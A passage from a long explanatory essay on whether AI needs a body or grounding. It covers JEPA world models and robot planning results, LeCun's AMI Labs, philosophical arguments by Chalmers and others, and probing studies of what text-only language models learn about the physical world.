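The loss also has a flaw. If the encoder outputs the same list *c* for every image, the predictor only has to output *c* too, and the loss is ‖*c* − *c*‖² = 0. This is the lowest possible loss, but the encoder now gives a kitchen and a highway the same summary. Researchers call this failure "collapse" and have tried several ways to prevent it.

One remedy is to take the target, enc(*y*), from a second copy of the encoder. The copy's weights are a running average of the original's rather than being trained directly, which makes it harder for the whole system to drift toward a constant output. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that it has little theoretical support, because it does not generally minimize any well-defined quantity. Another remedy is to use an encoder already trained on other images and freeze its weights. This prevents collapse but also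 stops the encoder from learning new features. A third system, PLDM, adds penalties to its loss, giving it seven terms that are difficult to balance.

LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University proposed a simpler solution in *LeJEPA* (2025). They add one penalty, called SIGReg, that is high unless the summaries of many different images form a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve that spreads out equally in every direction. A collapsed encoder puts every image at the same point, so it gets a large penalty. Measuring the shape of a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is hard. SIGReg therefore projects the cloud onto many random lines, 1,024 of them in LeWorldModel, and checks how closely the points on each line follow a bell curve. A mathematical theorem guarantees that a cloud that matches along every possible line has the right shape overall. The full loss is then

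total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × SIGReg

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. LeWorldModel uses 0.1, and this is the only setting that needs careful tuning.

*LeJEPA* proves that Gaussian summaries minimize the worst-case error on later tasks, and reports tests on more than 60 network designs. A year later, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that SIGReg does not produce a Gaussian distribution and argued that it shouldn't be designed to. Their looser penalty reached the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with about a fifth as many passes through the data. SIGReg does prevent collapse, but the explanation for why it works may be wrong.

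### Planning with a world model

To plan with a JEPA, a robot needs a goal, which researchers usually supply as a photograph of the finished task. The encoder summarizes the photograph and the current camera image. The software then generates many random action sequences, uses the predictor to work out where each would lead, and measures how far each predicted result is from the goal. It keeps the best sequences, generates new ones like them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

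Suppose that an arm is holding a cup, and the goal photograph shows the cup 20 centimeters to the right. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the summary be a single number, the cup's position, which starts at 0. The software tries four plans of two moves each:

| First move | Second move | Predicted position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm right | 5 cm left | 7 cm | 13 cm |
| 6 cm right | 8 cm right | 14 cm | 6 cm |
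| 10 cm right | 6 cm right | 16 cm | 4 cm |
| 3 cm left | 4 cm right | 1 cm | 19 cm |

The second and third plans are the best, and their average is 8 centimeters followed by 7. The software tries new plans close to that average, and one of them, 11 centimeters followed by 8, should bring the cup within a centimeter of the goal. The arm makes the first move. If the cup slips and stops at 9 centimeters, the next camera image shows this, and the software plans the remaining 11 centimeters. LeCun's 2023 argument about multiplying errors assumed that language models could not make this kind of correction.

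Real summaries are much harder to interpret. V-JEPA 2, the best-known model of this type, describes each frame with about 360,000 numbers. Planning also becomes difficult when a task requires first moving further from the goal. For example, if the cup is still on the table, the arm may have to move away from its position in the goal photograph to fetch it. A planner that looks only one step ahead will reject that move because it increases the distance.

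### V-JEPA 2

Meta's research laboratory published V-JEPA 2 in 2025, when LeCun still worked there. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, an encoder with up to a billion weights learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million photographs. The software divided each clip into small blocks and hid some, and the predictor was trained to infer the summaries of the hidden blocks from the visible ones. The system took no actions and received no labels.

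The researchers then froze the encoder and trained small networks to answer questions using its summaries. V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3 percent on a test of recognizing movements, compared with 69.7 percent for the best rival video encoder they tested themselves. Another test used cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view and required the model to predict which action would begin one second later. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over actions, compared with 27.6 percent for the best earlier system, which relied on a language model. V-JEPA 2 became less accurate when it had to predict further ahead.

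Video alone cannot teach a model how a particular robot arm responds to commands. In the second stage, the researchers therefore trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The video came from a public collection called DROID and included failed attempts. The predictor also received the gripper's position in each frame, and the change in position between consecutive frames served as the action. It received no rewards and no information about what the operator was trying to do.

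The researchers tested the resulting model on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, without further training. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. In the second laboratory they also compared it with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip company NVIDIA. They gave Octo and Cosmos extra training on DROID.

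| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | not compared | not compared |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | not compared | not compared |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
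| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Each laboratory made only ten attempts per task, so small differences mean little, but V-JEPA 2's lead with cups is too large to be luck. Octo had learned from more than a million recorded robot movements before its extra training, while V-JEPA 2 used only about 23,000 recordings. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, so picking up and placing one object would have taken over an hour. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds, although it considered ten times as many plans at each step.

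V-JEPA 2 needed some help from the researchers. To have it pick up and place objects, they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on about one hour of robot recordings for every 16,000 hours of internet video, so it learned almost entirely by watching, without a body. This fits LeCun's view that a machine can learn how the world works mostly by observation. It is harder to reconcile with Held and Hein's conclusion from their kitten experiment that an animal must move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight.

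The number of hours does not measure how much each stage mattered. Without the robot recordings, V-JEPA 2 could not have chosen any action. Those recordings came from a physical robot, although an accurate simulator might have supplied similar data. People with bodies also filmed the internet videos, pointing their cameras at what mattered to them. Moving cups is a sensorimotor skill, so even perfect scores would not have shown that a model trained this way can reason about anything else.

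### Longer plans, simulated worlds and touch

Several papers from 2026 address V-JEPA 2's weaknesses. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the training so that the model also predicts summaries of the visible blocks, among other improvements. The model's success rate at grasping with a real robot rose by 20 percentage points.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), co-written by LeCun, removed the need for intermediate photographs by adding a second world model that predicts over longer time steps. This model makes a rough plan, and the original model uses the predicted states as intermediate goals. Given only a photograph of the finished task, the arm picked up and placed a cup 70 percent of the time and a box 60 percent of the time. According to French Tech Journal's summary of the paper (2026), the original planner never succeeded with the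 cup under these conditions.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting each level of planning learn its own kind of summary. In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, had to find its way through a maze using camera images. A single-level planner succeeded 18 percent of the time and a three-level one 73 percent, with less computation. Dividing the task into stages and giving each level its own kind of summary both contributed. Three levels that shared one kind of summary did only about half as well, and using more abstract summaries without dividing the task into stages never raised success above about 31 percent.

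The higher levels retained the ant's location but lost the positions of its legs, which swing too quickly to predict far ahead. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a JEPA will discard unpredictable detail by itself. The effect was weak in the data on handling objects, where the fastest and slowest movements were closer in speed. Adding a third level made performance worse on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short. On video of real robots, Zhang and colleagues checked the plans against recordings but did not have a robot carry them out.

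Because LeCun thinks a simulated world can provide grounding, models that learn entirely in simulation are also relevant to his position. One of them, LeWorldModel, has just 15 million weights and can learn on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it with a method psychologists use on infants, showing it impossible events and looking for signs of surprise. Its prediction errors rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, but not significantly when an object changed color. It had learned that objects don't jump from place to place, without having a physical body or being told. That is only a small part of what an infant knows, and the simulated worlds were very simple.

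*RoboJEPA* (2026) found that success on a real robot arm generally rose with model size across grasping, lifting, and pick-and-place tasks. The paper also tested π0.5, a newer vision-language-action model than Octo. It picked up and placed objects 53 percent of the time but never lifted one on request, probably because the word "lift" is rare in DROID's instructions. RoboJEPA receives its goal as a photograph, so it doesn't depend on the wording.

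*FeelWorld* (2026), which adds a sense of touch, offers the most interesting result for defenders of embodiment. In 40 attempts at each task with a real robot, it grasped fruit 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for V-JEPA 2, and inserted a USB plug 75 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent. A camera can show that a plug is in roughly the right place, but not whether it has gone in properly. A version that used touch throughout, instead of only at the stage when contact mattered, inserted the plug 50 percent of the time.

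Internet video contains no recordings of touch, so a machine that needs touch data must get it from a robot, a person wearing sensors or a simulation. FeelWorld is therefore good evidence that watching is not enough for handling objects skillfully. LeCun can accept this, since he counts touch among the senses that could ground a machine. FeelWorld would support the stronger view, that intelligence needs a body, only if touch also improved abilities that don't involve contact with objects.

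JEPA may also become a component of language-based systems rather than replace them. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) adds V-JEPA 2's summaries to robot models built on language models. On a real-world task, picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate, the combined model beat the original with a fifth as many training examples.

### World models that generate video

Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reproduces the launch text of LeCun's company, which repeats his view that generative approaches "do not work well" on sensor data. Several other laboratories are nevertheless building world models that generate video.

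Google DeepMind's Genie predicts the next state from the present one and the user's action, so it meets the definition of a world model even though its predictions are pictures. An agent can also practice inside a generated world. According to a blog post by the cloud company AWS, Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes about 20,000 consecutive decisions, without interacting with the game during training. This result supports LeCun's view that a virtual world can be enough, although it came from the kind of model he argues against.

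NVIDIA has continued to develop Cosmos since the comparison with V-JEPA 2, and its *Beyond VLAs* reports that Cosmos 3 learned from 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. Versions trained further on DROID predict the robot's movements and the future camera views together, so they do not need to search through hundreds of plans. The smaller version can control a robot 15 times a second using an onboard computer. The older Cosmos was therefore slow because of its planning method, and its slowness is no longer a good argument against video models in general.

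Some evidence supports LeCun. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a study which found that a video model's internal states become useful for choosing actions through learning to predict rather than learning to reconstruct images. But many video generators also learn by predicting what comes next, so this finding does not rule them out. Robot tests with equal data and computing power would be more informative. The 2025 test was far from equal, since Cosmos had been trained on about 20 times as much video and evaluated a tenth as many plans.

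The two camps agree that language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves. Yilun Du, a computer scientist whose robot system generates video of its actions before it performs them, explains this in Harvard's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination*, and LeCun says much the same. Whichever design works better, neither needs a body for most of its training. Cosmos 3 was also trained mostly on video, with more than 40 videos for every sample of action.

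### AMI Labs

LeCun announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the goal was to build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions. AMI Labs' chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health technology company Nabla. It has its headquarters in Paris and offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore.

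In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors that included NVIDIA, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its value at $3.5 billion before the new money. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that the company had no product or research results of its own at the time. NVIDIA also develops Cosmos, so it is backing both approaches.

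AMI Labs lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare among its intended uses. Only some of these involve a robot. A model that monitors a chemical plant needs sensor data and has to predict what opening a valve will do, but it doesn't need limbs. The company's motto, that real intelligence starts in the world rather than in language, matches LeCun's position on grounding and does not mention bodies.

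LeCun said at the launch that the first models would come "quickly", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). LeBrun was more cautious, saying in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company was starting with fundamental research and was not the kind of startup that can release a product in three months. The company's main public output so far has been research, including H-JEPA and its code. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, described the company as being in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

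## The case that intelligence needs no body

LeCun thinks a machine needs contact with a rich world to be intelligent, but not a body. Some philosophers and computer scientists think it could be intelligent with less. Many of them start from functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature cry out and avoid the cause. A brain can be in such a state, and in principle a computer can too.

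In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon introduced AI's version of this idea, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A symbol system stores patterns, combines them into expressions such as "the cup is on the table", and has processes that create, copy and change those expressions. Newell and Simon proposed that such a system has everything general intelligence requires, and that no other kind of system could produce it. They called the system "physical" only because it obeys the laws of physics, so a computer without a body qualifies. Language models cast doubt on the second claim because they compute with long lists of numbers instead of explicit symbols.

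Ma and Narayanan trace functionalism in AI back to this hypothesis. According to them, functionalists believe that intelligence depends neither on the hardware nor on what the symbols refer to. But functionalism supports only the claim about hardware. Functionalists define pain partly by its links to injury and avoidance, so they can consistently hold that some mental states need sense organs and limbs, made of any material. Newell and Simon's definition also connects symbols to things, since a symbol stands for an object only if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Functionalism is therefore an argument against the view that silicon is the wrong material for a mind, but not against the view that a mind needs some kind of body.

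At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing wrote that many people would start a machine on a very abstract activity such as chess. Another way was to give it the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English like a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both. Work on chess led to Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and early robots took hours to pick up a few blocks. Language models learned English in a way Turing did not list, without anyone pointing at things and naming them.

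### A thinker without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers the most extreme case, a mind that has never sensed anything, and argues against the thesis that a thinker must have had the capacity to sense. Aristotle and Hume held versions of this thesis, while Plato and Descartes rejected it. Thomas Aquinas thought it was true of humans but not of angels. Chalmers defines sensing very broadly, to include any input from outside and the feeling of one's own body, which makes the thesis harder to refute.

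Chalmers calls a being that thinks but has never had any senses, or even mental images, a "pure thinker". The closest historical example is the floating man of the 11th-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully grown in midair, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching, and still knows that he exists. He is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers knows of no human example, and thinks a person born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. His own example is an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

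Chalmers reasons that a thinking system without senses or a body is conceivable, and that whatever is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out. He looks for a theory that would rule out such a system. Some theories tie thought to the senses, and others to the thinker's surroundings, tools, body or movements. Each has a weak version, in which some thoughts depend on these things, and a strong version, in which all thoughts do. Chalmers finds good evidence only for the weak versions. For example, the concept "red" plausibly depends on sight, but the concept "two" does not seem to depend on any sense.

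A pure thinker could do logic and mathematics and think about itself. It could also have concepts such as cause, law and truth, and wonder whether something outside it was causing its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or actions such as walking and dancing. It would understand space only as mathematics. It could not think about Barack Obama or water in the way people do, because nothing would connect it to them.

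A language model receives and produces text, so Chalmers adds language to his imaginary thinker. The thinker can now think about Obama, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers and writers that began with Obama. Newspaper readers who have never met him depend on the same kind of chain. The thinker's grasp of "red" would still be incomplete.

In March 2023 Chalmers and LeCun took opposite sides in a public debate at New York University about whether language models need sensory grounding to understand anything. Chalmers's paper answers the essay by Browning and LeCun and several similar critiques. In his summary, they all argue that genuine thought requires senses and language models have no senses, so language models have no genuine thought. If a pure thinker is possible, genuine thought does not require senses and the argument fails.

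However, this refutes a stronger claim than Browning and LeCun made. They granted that language models have some understanding, though a shallow one, and Chalmers accepts that a mind without senses would have gaps. The two sides disagree about how much is missing. Chalmers points out that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on exams such as those for law school, and the scores were equal or very similar. He also argues that if someone fully described all the images in text, a powerful enough text-only model should do about as well on written tasks as one trained on the images.

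LeCun could accept all of this. His complaint is that nobody has written down most of what a child sees, and law school exams are weak evidence of whether a model knows how a cup falls.

A better reply from defenders of embodiment is that Chalmers describes a finished mind without explaining how it could develop. He assumes that his thinker has the concept "two". Dreyfus's claim was about learning, and what Chalmers says about a person born without senses supports that claim in the human case. Chalmers can answer that engineers need not copy human development, but conceivability can't settle whether they can build such a mind another way. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers himself recommends building models that perceive, talk and act in virtual worlds as a step toward conscious AI.

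### Four abilities and a digital world

Ma and Narayanan describe something closer to what engineers might build. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anything that has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience is intelligent.
2. Motivation requires ranking some situations as better than others. Symbols alone provide no ranking, so it has to come from something outside them, but this need not be a physical place.
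3. Prediction requires no grounding at all, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.
4. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, in surroundings with consistent rules. Software can provide such surroundings.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to judge results, which again takes grounding, and a way to improve them. Programs already improve by trial and error in games such as chess and Go.
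6. A system without a body can therefore have all four abilities, so intelligence does not require a body.

Ma and Narayanan also conclude that intelligence requires grounding, but steps 1 to 5 only address what is enough for intelligence. To show that grounding is necessary, they would also have to show that nothing can be intelligent without the abilities that depend on it. They compare their list with five published definitions, including those of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet, and argue that prediction alone satisfies none of them. This does not rule out a mind like Chalmers's pure thinker, which proves theorems without any contact with the world. If such a mind is possible and counts as intelligent, intelligence requires neither a body nor grounding.

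The conclusion about bodies follows largely from step 1, because none of the four abilities is defined in physical terms. One of the five definitions comes from the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1958 included dealing effectively with one's environment in his definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan take "environment" to include digital ones, but Wechsler designed tests for people, who have to deal with physical surroundings such as stairs and traffic. A critic could add the ability to cope with unfamiliar physical surroundings to the list and reach the opposite conclusion just as easily. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions might lead to other conclusions.

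Their definition is also easy to satisfy. A program that teaches itself Go has a goal, predicts how positions will develop, finds out what its moves lead to and learns from its games. It seems to have all four abilities within Go, but it is a narrow AI. The argument applies to AGI only if the system has these abilities across a wide range of tasks.

Ma and Narayanan offer a better example, a thought experiment about a language model that runs on a server, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools and moves around the internet. A person asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes and small programs, compare what each earns and put more effort into whatever pays best. The person transfers money, completes identity checks and gets the model into websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

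Whether this agent's words are grounded depends on the word. If the agent deletes a file and then lists the folder's contents, the file will be gone, whatever the agent expected. So "file", "delete" and "empty" are connected to something outside its text that follows fixed rules. A file named "cup", though, contains only more text. Harnad showed how a learner who has grounded the right core vocabulary can learn other words from definitions. But words for the contents of a computer seem unlikely to be enough to define "heavy", "wet" or "hungry", and nobody has shown that they are.

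The internet offers more than a simulation because parts of it are connected to the physical world. An agent that predicts tomorrow's temperature can check a weather station's reading, and an agent that sells software finds out whether anyone pays. But this feedback often contains little detail. An agent that receives a refund request learns that something went wrong, but not necessarily what.

Defenders of embodiment can also object that the agent borrows its helper's body. Executives who give instructions by phone depend on other people's bodies too, and nobody attributes the executives' intelligence to the people who carry out the instructions. But those executives grew up with bodies, so the comparison doesn't answer Dreyfus's claim about learning.

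Some critics say digital data are too coarse to capture a continuous world. Ma and Narayanan reply with a theorem from signal processing. A recording can capture a signal completely if it samples the signal more than twice as often as its fastest vibration. A compact disc takes 44,100 samples a second, which covers sounds of up to about 22,000 vibrations a second, slightly beyond the limit of human hearing. Being digital is therefore no obstacle in itself, but someone still has to make the recordings, and nobody has recorded most of what a surfer feels on a wave.

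Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire an intuitive sense of physics, though they don't think intelligence requires a body. They also expect AI to arise first in embodied systems. That looks doubtful in late 2026, when the systems with the widest range of abilities have no bodies. By their own definition, it may have been wrong from the start, since programs learned Go without a body years ago.

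### Can text alone ground words?

Ma and Narayanan do not say whether a model can ground its words from text alone. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that it can in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in final form in February 2026. They are replying partly to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two castaways on neighboring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways.

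Bender and Koller thought the octopus would give itself away when asked for, say, instructions for building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they imagine an octopus that never gives itself away and ask whether its words could be about coconuts.

People use "grounding" for at least five things. A word can be connected to the thing it names, to sights and movements stored in the same mind, to other words, to an understanding between two speakers, or to a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only the connection to the thing itself solves the grounding problem. If they are right, Harnad's solution is incomplete, because linking the word "horse" to an internal image of a horse only connects one internal state to another. He still has to explain what makes the image an image of a horse.

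Their own explanation comes from theories of how brains represent the world. Some cells in the visual part of the brain fire when an edge is in view. According to these theories, the cells represent edges because edges make them fire and because evolution kept them for carrying this information. The evolutionary history is needed to explain how a cell can be wrong. A cell is wrong if it fires when there is no edge, because its function is to detect edges. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong because it has no such function.

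Language models carry information about the world indirectly. People write about rain partly because it rains, so patterns in their writing carry information about rain. Most people likewise know about quarks only through books and teachers. Training on feedback gives a model's internal states a history of selection. When people rate the model's answers for accuracy, training preserves the states that help it give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learning to predict text can provide such a history in limited domains, such as board games, where a network trained only on lists of moves learned to track the position on the board.

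Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In Google's SayCan system, a language model broke down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the model, so they think the robot did not help ground the model's words. In a summary on the Brains Blog, they say that newer robot models are different because engineers train them on images, language and movements together, and training keeps internal states that help the robot succeed. A body can therefore add grounding if what happens to the body changes the model.

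Harnad's best reply to the comparison with quarks is that people learn about quarks from books, but they learned other words, such as "small" and "push", from direct experience. A language model learns everything secondhand. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this difference is substantial but deny that it prevents a model's words from referring to things.

Feedback from people also raises a problem, because raters reward what they believe to be true. If most raters believed the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, training would favor answers that repeated the mistake. A critic could then say that the model's internal states have the function of tracking raters' beliefs rather than the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a state may have the function of tracking facts and perform it badly. But they need some way to distinguish such a state from one that accurately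 tracks raters' opinions.

Other critics doubt that the theory explains enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without reference. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog summary, notes that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behavior. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) doubt that language is enough for the greatest human achievements, whatever its words refer to. They argue that symphonies and complex scientific theories also took invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and that chatbots have no body and apparently no awareness. But if chatbots lack both, their shortcomings can't show which of the two matters.

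Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the comparison with controllers because they don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. Brain cells, for example, can represent edges without understanding them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only the connection between a representation and what it represents is relevant, but says they have not solved the problem.

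### Learning from digital experience

The actual results of an action are more informative feedback than a rater's opinion. This is a central theme of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in learning by trial and error. They argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Someone who has baked and eaten a cake, for example, can judge the recipe better than a rater who has only read it.

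The essay divides recent AI into three eras, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. Programs such as AlphaGo belong to an era of simulation, and GPT-3 began an era of human data. The era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more while a program checked its work. All of its experience was digital, and whether a proof passed the check did not depend on whether a person found it convincing.

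This fits a view that Sutton has held for years. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes his 2019 argument that the biggest advances come from machines that improve themselves using massive computing power and little built-in knowledge. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long periods, plan, and act in their surroundings as well as talk. Either a robot or a software agent could do all of this.

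A defender of embodiment can reply that mathematics is an unusually favorable case. A proof checker shows clearly and within moments whether a proof is valid, applies the same rules every time, and lets the system fail millions of times with little harm. Caring for a patient or running a school has none of these advantages. The cake example also relies on a person who can taste the cake. Silver and Sutton could use instruments or people's reports to supply such feedback, so the agent would not need a body, but a person or instrument would still have to be in contact with the physical world.

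LeCun would object for a different reason. He agrees that acting helps a system learn about causes, but he thinks learning by trial and error alone takes far too many attempts, as with the car on the cliff road. Silver and Sutton also want their agents to plan, so the disagreement is partly about how much an agent should learn by watching before it acts, and neither position requires the agent to have a physical body.

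### What remains in dispute

Even LeCun accepts that language models excel at mathematics and coding, so the dispute is no longer about whether a machine without a body can do any difficult intellectual work. Someone who considers a body part of intelligence itself can still deny that such a machine is thinking, and none of these arguments proves them wrong.

Harnad's disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is similar. They could agree about every answer a model will give and still disagree about whether its words mean anything to the model itself.

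Two other disagreements do have practical consequences. Silver and Sutton's approach has worked where a program can check the results, but it is uncertain how well skills learned there will carry over to work with slow or ambiguous feedback. It is also uncertain how much a model can learn about the physical world from text. Chalmers expects the gaps to be mostly in what things look and feel like, while LeCun expects them to include common sense about how objects behave. Researchers can test this by taking models trained only on text and asking them about objects they have never seen.

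## What a model can learn about the physical world from text

Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, LeCun said he believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it.

The prediction was wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in a 2024 essay that GPT-4 easily answered such questions about a year after the interview. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have learned the answer from the transcript, because nearly all its training data dated from before October 2021. But it was also trained on images, so its success doesn't prove that text alone is enough.

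LeCun's premise was false in any case. Physics textbooks have long asked students about a crate on the bed of an accelerating truck, which is the same problem. The crate keeps up with the truck as long as

*a* ≤ *μg*

where *a* is the truck's acceleration, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 meters per second squared) and *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip. If *μ* is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 meters per second squared, and a gentle push on a table stays well below that. A sudden jerk exceeds it, which is how people pull a tablecloth out from under the dishes. So text contains both the answer and an exception that LeCun left out.

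LeCun's later defense is more general. In 2024 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models can produce plans for everyday situations, but only if they have trained on similar ones, and that otherwise they "regurgitate the template". In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he said that developers train models on the common questions, but there are always many rarer ones, on which a system that seemed smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

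In 2022 he said that the information was missing from text, but now he says that models can use it only in familiar forms. The new claim is more plausible but also harder to refute, since he can attribute any correct answer to similar examples in the training data. To test it, researchers need evidence that a model has worked out something general, and some have looked for that evidence inside the network.

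### A board inside a network

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

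Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They gave it neither the rules nor any indication that the game had a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization alone does not explain this, because a second model, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal choices only 0.02 percent of the time when tested on games with all four.

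Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training a probe, a small separate network that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Most of the information therefore came from the model's training rather than the probe's own calculations.

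The researchers then adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe read one white disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise partly restore the original position. The model now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is the most important part of the experiment because it shows that the model used its internal board to choose moves.

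Two later papers made the result more convincing. Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe because simple ones misclassified at least 20 percent of squares. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a simple probe works well if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to several other language models and found that they also learned the layout of the board.

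Learning to predict a sequence can therefore produce a model of whatever generates the sequence, which defeats the general argument that prediction yields only surface statistics. But Othello is an unusually easy world to learn, with 64 squares, exact rules, no hidden information and almost unlimited data. When Li and colleagues trained the model on about 110,000 expert games instead of 20 million random ones, it chose illegal moves 5 percent of the time, and the probe was wrong about more than 9 percent of squares. Text is a much less complete record of the physical world than game transcripts are of Othello. People have written a great deal about cups, for example, without recording every position of every cup.

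### Maps, dates and colors

Language models trained on ordinary text also learn some of the world's geography. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT gave Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, the names of tens of thousands of places, and trained simple probes to read latitude and longitude from the model's internal numbers. The probes placed cities and landmarks roughly where they belong on a map. Other probes recovered the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines. When the researchers left whole countries out of a probe's training, it located places in those countries less accurately but still better than chance, so the map came partly, but not entirely, from the probe.

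Color is a harder case for a text-only model because people learn it by sight. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared such models' representations of color words with a standard chart that places similar-looking colors close together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that the two arrangements correspond, although the models were trained only on text.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could connect this kind of structure to something outside ordinary language. They gave GPT-3 a few small grids written out in text, each labeled with a direction such as "left" or "north", and asked it to label new grids with directions missing from the examples. It often succeeded, even when they rotated all the directions by the same angle, but not when they assigned the direction words at random. GPT-3 had learned how the directions relate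 to one another and needed only a few examples to match them to the grids.

These results fit Chalmers's idea that a mind without senses would have gaps but could still grasp structure. A text-only model can learn that orange lies between red and yellow. But if the appearance of every color shifted one place around the color wheel, orange would still lie between red and yellow, so the model can't learn from these relations what any of the colors looks like.

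### What people born blind know about color

People born blind are in a similar position with color. They can learn about shape and size by touch, but only sight detects color, so nearly everything they know about it comes from other people's words.

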